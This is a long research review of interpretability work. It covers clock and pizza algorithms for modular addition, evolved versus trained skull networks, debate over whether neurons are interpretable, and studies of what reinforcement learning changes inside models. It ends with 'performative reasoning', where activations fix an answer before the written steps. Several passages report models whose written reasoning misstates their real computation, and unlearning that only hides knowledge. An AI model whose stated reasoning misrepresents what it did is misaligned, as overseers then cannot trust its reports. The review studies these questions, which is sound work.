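The *clock* algorithm, which earlier researchers had already found in similar networks, then adds the two angles. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity

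cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. It gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The *pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints between 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 8 and 5 all lie on one line through the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 13, which is 1 on a clock. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

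Midpoints for the same sum can be on either side of the centre, as those for 10 and 3 and for 8 and 5 are. The network therefore has to ignore the side, and it can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The score for a candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are and falls to zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles with different values of k, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza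 network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with all of them it was 100%.

The researchers told the algorithms apart in two main ways. First, they compared how a candidate's score responds to small changes in the position of each input. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so both inputs should have the same effect. This symmetry measured 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Second, they compared the networks' scores with each algorithm's formula. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

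Which algorithm a network learned depended on design details unrelated to the task. Networks with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, tended to learn the clock algorithm because attention makes multiplication easy, while networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, the algorithm that networks learned switched fairly sharply, and wider networks needed stronger attention before the switch. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles at all.

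An evaluator that sees only the final answers would give all these networks full marks, but one that also sees the scores might notice that the pizza network favours the correct answer less strongly when two numbers are nearly opposite. So the argument depends on how much of the output the evaluator sees. A single written solution shows which tokens the model picked, but not how close the alternatives scored.

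A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how different the two algorithms are. It finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues. For example, one group of neurons in a pizza network responds to numbers spaced about four apart. That narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings narrow it further. Clock networks show the same pattern.

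Both descriptions can be right, because two networks can follow the same procedure at one level of detail and different procedures at a finer one. The answer to "by what procedure?", one of the four questions that define problem organisation, therefore depends on the level of detail, and the right level depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza procedure, but ordinary arithmetic is enough to predict an intact network's answers.

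### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler task and finds a greater internal contrast. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display its whole behaviour as a picture too.

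One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed a user 15 images, the user chose one or more as parents, and an algorithm produced the next generation by altering the networks that generated the parents. The site set no target, and users chose whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same structure but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until it reproduced the skull.

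The two pictures look identical, but the neurons that produce them are organised differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists from layer to layer, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the researchers found no symmetry until the final output. The 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

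They describe the trained network as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it splits a single idea into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, such as separate mechanisms for the left and right halves of a face. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network stores each idea once, reuses it where needed, and keeps unrelated ideas apart. The difference is like that between copied-and-pasted code and a well-organised library.

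To see whether this mattered, the researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show each network at its best, and released all the others for comparison.

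Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly, but in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They tried an alternative set of combinations and also changed many weights together in random directions, which avoids having to choose combinations. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways.

No test of outputs could separate the networks here, because they appear to agree on every input. The difference appears when the weights change. Further training changes the weights, so two models with equal scores may respond differently to the same training. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured models to be worse at learning new things, at generalising where data are scarce, and at creative work. The skull example makes this prediction plausible but doesn't test it in a language model.

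The main weakness is that these are toy networks, as the researchers acknowledge. Each learned a single picture. The trained one had a target colour for every pixel, so it could copy both halves of the face without representing that they matched. A language model can't memorise an answer to every input it will receive, so training may be more likely to produce mechanisms that work in many contexts.

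Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence from language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time instead of nine. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. That may be true, but a single adding mechanism that sometimes misreads a list would make the same mistakes, so the answers alone don't establish their conclusion. They also accept that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the fracture could remain underneath. If so, only evidence from inside the models can show whether it is there.

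### Are the neurons cleaner than that?

Some internal evidence from late 2026 suggests that large models are tidier than many researchers had thought. The older view was that most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each does several unrelated jobs. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts together.

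*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations are given.

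On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start by responding to a single idea and come to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call them unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

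IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Goodfire's own companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. It also reports that the prediction error of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose by only 2.9% when the weakest 92.2% of activations were removed from its expert layers, which handle different tokens with different groups of neurons.

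A reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear function, 286,000 functions per token are not a procedure that a person can follow. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), focuses on the choice of test prompts, since one reason to look inside a model is to predict what it will do in unexpected situations.

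If the optimists are right about the neurons, their findings would be evidence against the idea that large language models are as entangled as the skull network, but much weaker evidence against fracture. A model with one clean neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples would do well on any measure of clean neurons, even though it had split counting in two. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that a model recalls a fact through several readable paths, and that making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

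The same steps can come from differently organised models even when the neurons are easy to interpret. The two paths the model used to add 36 and 59 consist of features with clear meanings, yet its explanation that it carried the 1 was wrong. Interpretable neurons don't help an evaluator that reads only the text, but researchers who can examine the models' internals would find it easier to guess where two models differ and to choose an intervention that would reveal the difference.

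Even evidence from inside the model can fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as with the pizza and clock formulas, instead of accepting the first one that fits.

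Research on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous information, shows why the effort can be worthwhile. A model that has lost the information and a model that has stopped using it can both fail the same exam. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how.

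## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

If a model passes a test after reinforcement learning that it failed before, it may have gained an ability or started to use one it already had. It may also have known the answers already and learned only to put them where the grader checks. The reasoning steps can look better in all three cases, but the computation behind them has changed by very different amounts. Unlearning raises the reverse question of whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it.

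### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Researchers distinguish elicitation, which makes better use of what a base model can already do, from creation, which adds something it could not do. The usual test needs no access to activations. It relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

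P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts include a success about 92% of the time. Training that raises this chance to 50% therefore increases pass@1 greatly but pass@256 very little. If training lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, both should rise.

By this test, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards looks mostly like elicitation. When Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, average pass@256 fell by 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to GRPO, which gets no training signal from problems on which every attempt fails, though those are the problems that would extend the model's abilities.

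To remedy this, they ran three rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems around that limit, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but that the label "reinforcement learning" explains little by itself. On this view, training that makes a model's rare successes common is still elicitation. Training creates an ability when rewards combine with search, interaction or new information to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise have reached.

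*KARL* (2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities in a more interactive setting, with the model GLM 4.5 Air working as an agent. After three rounds of training, its best result from two attempts beat the original model's best from 16. That is a large shift, but 16 attempts can miss problems that the original model occasionally solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, it has an 85% chance of failing all 16.

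A large gain in accuracy may depend on few changes to the text. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering nine-tenths of the gain from training.

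The trained model habitually began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with the same word, then letting it continue on its own, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which was about a third of the gain from training. The word has no mathematical content, and an editor would cut it. But it is part of the input for every token the model generates afterwards, and it appears to make a more successful kind of response more likely.

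The later insertions contributed more than the opening. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues kept the opening "Alright" but used the base model's own first choices at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. Sharpening the base model's preferences, which makes likely text even likelier, gave no consistent gain on these problems.

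The mixed responses also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Training apparently made some of the useful variety in the base model's responses harder to reach. The experiment shows where in the text the important choices occur, but not what the trained model represented when it made them.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, they can't compare checkpoints by matching feature numbers, because feature 4,974 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 4,974 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They train one autoencoder on pooled activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, then freeze it, so that a feature number refers to the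 same direction throughout training.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50. The dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They measured drift using activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, and focused on layer 27, near the output.

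Let z_f,i(t) be the activation of feature f on problem i at checkpoint t. The feature's average over N problems, and its drift over the whole of training, are

ā_f(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ z_f,i(t)

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where 0 is the original model and T the final checkpoint. A positive drift means that training amplified the feature, and a negative one that training suppressed it.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and they changed smoothly. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Du and colleagues call the overall change small, but that depends on the measure, since the set of active features changed by about 28% between the original model and the final checkpoint.

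The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the generated tokens on which it was most active. The amplified features responded to paragraph and step breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, the markers around mathematical notation, and arithmetic operators. The suppressed features responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting prose. In a question about pencils that cost 40 cents each, the object and unit features would respond to words like "pencils" and "cents".

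This doesn't mean that the trained model had lost the information about the pencils. Drift is an average at one position, and the model can still attend to the question as it writes. Operators also may not count as formatting, because a plus sign is part of the calculation as well as its layout.

The same group tested whether the model had become better at mathematics or only at presenting its answers. The training reward required the right number inside answer markers or a box. *Strict* accuracy applies that rule, while *lenient* accuracy counts a correct answer however the model presents it. On one problem, the original model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the markers, so it failed the strict test. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the markers.

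They then tried to produce the effect of training by steering. They added the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations at layer 27:

x′ = x + α Σ d_f

Here x is the original list of activations, d_f is the direction of feature f, the sum runs over the amplified features, and α sets the strength.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the required markers |
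|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered with α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, steered with α = 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled strict accuracy, but lenient accuracy rose by only about three points, well within the margin of error. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore in how the model presented its answers. Steering at the right strength recovered all of the gain from training in this test, compared with around 80% in the paper's overall estimate. Steering in random directions produced no similar peak in accuracy.

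About 86% of the feature amplification happened in the first 50 steps. The scores then seemed to level off, which Du and colleagues traced to a schedule that kept shrinking the learning rate. When they continued from the plateau for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of responses had the markers. The original model's lenient accuracy on this comparison was 30.0%, so longer training improved problem solving as well as formatting, though formatting improved much more.

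Even some of that improvement may come from drawing out abilities the model already had. The researchers found 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got right only after training, but the untrained version solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. On this kind of problem, putting worked examples in the prompt also helped almost as much as training. It raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the trained model without examples. On harder problems, though, the untrained model reached only 45.2% with examples, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

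The study also contains evidence of more than a change in formatting. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on the school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. In one example, the model without its arithmetic features kept writing what looked like structured reasoning, but with the wrong numbers.

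Adding these arithmetic features to the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept the features active throughout a response, whereas they faded in the original. Adding a fixed amount at one layer evidently can't replace whatever keeps them active. Measuring the features at the end of the prompt would miss this difference, because it develops while the model writes.

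### A trained noughts-and-crosses player

Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three real models on noughts and crosses, the game the invented player played. The models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The game has 5,478 legal positions, few enough for a program to calculate the best moves in every one. The reward gave equal weight to making a legal move, choosing a best move and using the required format.

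The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% after training in which it first learned to make legal moves. Llama-3.2-1B went from 8.0% to 27.3%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.4% to 42.1%. Format alone can't explain these gains, because the untrained models' accuracy was between 0.4% and 8.0% when the researchers forced them to use the exact template required.

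Memorising individual positions is an unlikely explanation too, because the strongest model did about as well on positions it had not trained on. But its accuracy depended on how the board was presented. It fell from 75.6% to 50.3% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. When two boards were rotations or reflections of each other and each had one best move, the model chose matching moves only about 60% of the time, whereas a player that used the symmetry would always choose matching moves.

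To see how the model arranged positions internally, Nagar and Tan read its activations at the last token of the prompt and passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. They then placed all the positions on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together. For each property of a position, such as whose turn it is, they calculated an F-statistic along the map's main axis. F is the variation between groups of positions divided by the variation within them, so a high value means the axis separates the groups cleanly.

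They also trained probes on the activations. The probe scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The exception is the symmetry score, which measures whether related boards have more similar activations than unrelated ones.

| Property | F at layer 12, before → after training | Probe score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
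| Stage of the game | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Symmetry group | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Before training, the map separated positions mainly by whose turn it was, and afterwards by how far the game had gone. Probes could decode both facts perfectly before and after training, but training changed how prominent they were on the map. Strategy stayed weak on the map and became no easier to decode from the activations.

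The reorganisation is smaller in the raw activations than on the map. Nagar and Tan also measured how much of the variation along the largest direction in the raw activations each property explained. The share explained by whose turn it was fell from 15% to 6%, in line with the F values, but the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 20%, so its rise appears only on the map.

It is also unclear whether the model uses this middle-layer arrangement to choose its move. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards that differed by one moved piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same swap at layers 13,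 17 and 21 changed nothing. Pushing activations along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was never switched the model to the other player's moves.

The written steps gave no indication of any of this. On a board with two Xs, one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, then chose a best move. In another case it wrote a conditional plan (if one player goes here, the other must block there) and chose a best move, but misdescribed the board in the same text. Scoring that plan on how strategic it sounded would have rewarded reasoning about the wrong position.

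Nagar and Tan conclude that the gains come from heavier use of information already explicit in the prompt, not from new strategic abstractions. Their evidence that no new abstractions formed is stronger than their evidence for heavier use of the prompt. Something made the model choose better moves, including on boards with at least five legal moves, where it found a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play. It may work out threats while it writes, or in a layer the researchers did not sample, and they acknowledge both possibilities.

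### Reading activations while the model writes

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much researchers miss when they examine a model's activations only at the end of the prompt. They compared seven related 7-billion-parameter models from different stages of training. For each model, they trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the final layer's activations, both before the model had written anything and at points during its response.

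Before the models wrote anything, the probe was usually less than five percentage points more accurate on the later models than on the base model. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the best later model gained about 2 points on the probe but 30 points when it could write out its reasoning. On reasoning tasks that were hard for the models, the probe's accuracy generally rose as the response went on, and it rose further in the strong reasoning models. On an easier deduction task, where the probe was almost perfect from the start, writing tended to lower its accuracy.

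The researchers then gave one model reasoning text written by other models. Its activations became about as informative as those of the model that wrote the text. Strings of dots of the same length, or reasoning about an unrelated problem, did not help. This fits the finding that QwQ's base model developed much the same encodings as QwQ when it processed the same text. Training may cause a large part of the changes inside a model indirectly, by changing the text the model writes and then reads.

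A simpler explanation for part of the result is that, once a solution is written out, the probe may be picking up an answer already in the text. Also, only one of the three reasoning models compared came from reinforcement learning alone, so the study is better evidence about reasoning training in general than about reinforcement learning.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school mathematics and found no clear trend in how well arithmetic errors could be detected from its activations. At each checkpoint, they inserted an error into a solution, for instance by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained probes to detect it from the activations that followed. The probes scored between about 0.80 and 0.84 throughout.

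The same method did detect a change at the final answer, where a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, the probe did little better than chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

There was little improvement to explain. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of training. If this model changed as early as the one Du and colleagues studied, most of the change had happened before the measurements began. A model could also get better at choosing a method without getting better at noticing a wrong sum.

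### Shared features and rare moves

Small changes at the end of a prompt might be typical of any further training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) checked this by training two copies of each base model on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's full solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on final answers. They used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and found similar patterns in an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

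They compared the copies using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one shared set of features. Each model has its own decoder, the part that turns features back into activations. For a feature k, they calculated

NRN = ‖W_k(tuned)‖ / (‖W_k(base)‖ + ‖W_k(tuned)‖)

where ‖W_k‖ is the size of the feature's entry in each decoder. A value of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few.

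The features also changed at different times. The 50 most distinctive features of the fine-tuned model appeared early and mostly stayed, whereas under reinforcement learning the top 50 kept changing until near the end. This finding and the early amplification in Fixed-SAE Track can both be true because the two studies measured different things. A handful of formatting features can grow quickly while the ranking of weaker ones keeps shifting. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, which makes it necessary to match features between checkpoints. Using a single dictionary avoids this problem.

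They then looked for features behind the models' improvement on tasks outside mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across all five tasks. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer between 12% and 56% of the questions correctly.

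The selection of questions makes these figures look stronger than they are. The base model had answered every question wrong and the trained model had answered every one right, so any disturbance could only help the base model and hurt the trained one. The tasks are also multiple-choice, so a random change of answer would often be correct. Formatting may be another factor, because the smaller base model may have known many of the answers but not how to give them. It scored 20.1% on a commonsense test with five options, which is what guessing would give, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger base model already scored 77.6% and did not improve.

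Features can't show whether training leads a model to solutions it had hardly ever tried, but this is easier to measure in chess, where every position has a limited number of legal moves and a program can judge them. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. To find how likely a model was to choose each move, they averaged over 128 of its reasoning traces.

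If training only sharpened existing preferences, the new probabilities would follow from the old ones by a single rule:

π_after(move) ∝ π_before(move)^α, with α greater than 1

The rule, which makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones less likely, fitted moderately well on average, but the best value of α varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which helps to explain why accuracy on the first attempt improved much more than accuracy over 16 attempts.

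In their written search, the models also considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves, but they looked no further ahead and still struggled with lines longer than five moves. A reader of the text would correctly conclude that the search had become broader. Whether training elicited or created a move that rises from 1% to first place depends partly on how those terms are defined, since pass@k with a large enough k would have found the move before training.

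### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models lacked at the start. Before training, the model in Fixed-SAE Track could already do much of the arithmetic it would get right after a short run, but it rarely used the answer markers, so training could easily raise its score by improving presentation. The noughts-and-crosses models played badly even when the researchers supplied the format, so their gain had to come from better moves. Both results are compatible with reinforcement learning strengthening whatever raises the score soonest.

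The studies also looked in different places:

| Study | Size of models | Where it measured | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, with descriptive checks at 3 and 7 billion | End of the prompt, mainly layer 27 | Drift that appears only during writing |
| Nagar and Tan | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | End of the prompt, 11 of 28 layers | Strategy worked out during writing, and concepts nobody tested for |
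| Bangera and Gupta | 1 billion | Inside the written solution and at the answer | The first 200 steps, and changes unrelated to arithmetic errors |
| Shi and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Features shared between models | Structure that a sparse set of features cannot capture |
| Shen and colleagues | 5 million to 1 billion | Move probabilities and written search | Everything in the activations |
| *Reasoning as State Transition* | Mainly 7 billion | Final layer, before and during writing | Earlier layers, and effects specific to reinforcement learning |

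At the end of the prompt, the model has read the problem but has not begun to write a solution. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, so many of its effects may appear only later, as the persistence of the arithmetic features did. A small change at the end of the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model still organises the problem in the same way. The change is mainly evidence about the first of the four questions, what the model represents about the task, and only at that moment.

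The measures differ in meaning as well as position. A fall in F shows that a property has become less prominent, but a probe may still read it perfectly. Ablation and patching test whether the model uses the information, but only for the features or layers that the researchers chose. A model can keep all its information, rearrange it, and make its decisions somewhere else, which is roughly what the noughts-and-crosses results look like.

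The length of training also matters, although step counts are hard to compare across studies because batch sizes and learning rates vary. In Fixed-SAE Track, the first 600 steps produced little beyond a formatting effect, and the next 2,000 improved lenient accuracy. Any short run is therefore a poor guide to the result of a long one.

### What this leaves open for frontier models

The two studies that followed features through training in most detail took their main measurements at the end of the prompt, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues found that the features amplified in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters also concerned operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical notation. Their ablation tests on these larger models were inconclusive, so it is uncertain how much the features contribute to correct answers.

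The slower changes could be larger or smaller in frontier models than in small ones. Frontier models usually follow formatting instructions well before this stage of training, so they have less to gain from learning where to put an answer. Their developers also train them for longer and on more varied tasks, including work with tools, which gives the slower changes more time to build up. But a larger base model may already represent threats, plans and symmetries that a small one does not, so training might only teach it to use them. Studying the small models can't establish which effect is larger.

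A more informative study would follow one large model from before reinforcement learning until it ends, with several checkpoints in the first few dozen steps. Each checkpoint would process the same written solutions and then write its own. The study would also need ablations at the points where the model makes its decisions. Outside researchers can seldom do this with leading commercial models, because the companies do not publish the weights or intermediate checkpoints.

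## When the answer is settled before the steps are written

The last of the four questions about problem organisation is when an answer becomes fixed. To study this, researchers need only a finished model whose activations they can read, not checkpoints from training, so they have been able to study it in much larger systems.

On some questions, the model's activations settle the answer before it writes its first step. If the text that follows still treats the question as open, it is *performative reasoning*. The term doesn't imply that the model has an audience or wants to impress one. The noughts-and-crosses player that always took the lowest-numbered empty square, and then wrote about having to block, was an invented example.

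In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux (MMLU from here on) covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers cut each response off at many points and tried to predict, from what came before the cut, which option the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct.

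### Three ways to catch the answer early

The first method reads activations. An ordinary linear probe looks at one token at a time, and on R1's MMLU responses it predicted the final choice only 32% of the time, when guessing would give about 28%. The model evidently doesn't keep its answer in readable form at every token. An *attention probe* takes in all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its usual form it calculates

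wᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

scores = V · Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the list of activations at token i in one layer, and wᵢ is the weight the probe gives to that token. Training sets q, which picks out the useful tokens, and V, which turns their weighted average into a score for each option. A last step converts the four scores into probabilities. The best attention probe for R1 was right 88% of the time on new MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in the response.

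Like any probe, it may pick up information that the model never uses. It may also partly work out the answer itself, by learning which kinds of question tend to have which answer. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training a second probe on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. This check is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on random labels could hardly predict real answers to new questions, however much it was able to learn. For GPQA-Diamond, the researchers reused the probes they had trained on MMLU, and accuracy fell to 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A low reading there may mean that the model was undecided, or only that the probe worked poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on.

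*Forced answering* needs no trained probe. The researchers stop the reasoning partway, insert text that closes it and opens an answer field, and read the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. This can underestimate the model's progress because abrupt interruptions are unlike its normal use, and small models seem to handle them especially badly. It can also overestimate how settled the answer was, because a model forced to answer may favour one option even if it had not already settled on it.

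For the third measurement, a grader model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the question, the options and the steps so far. It predicts which option the model is heading for, or returns "N/A" if the text doesn't show one. Its instructions were to treat a run through the options as neutral, to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and not to solve the question itself. The grader will lag behind the other two methods partly because it was designed to be this cautious, and a more perceptive reader might notice a leaning sooner. A grader that ignored its instructions and solved the question would instead make the text look more revealing than it was.

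The sign of performative reasoning is that the probe and the forced answer both match the final choice well before the grader can find it in the text. Because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, both methods predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the response, while the grader reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe had more than 90% confidence in option B immediately after the prompt. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

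On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together as the response went on. To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided each response into twentieths and compared how fast the accuracy of each method was rising:

gap = average of |ΔP − ΔG|

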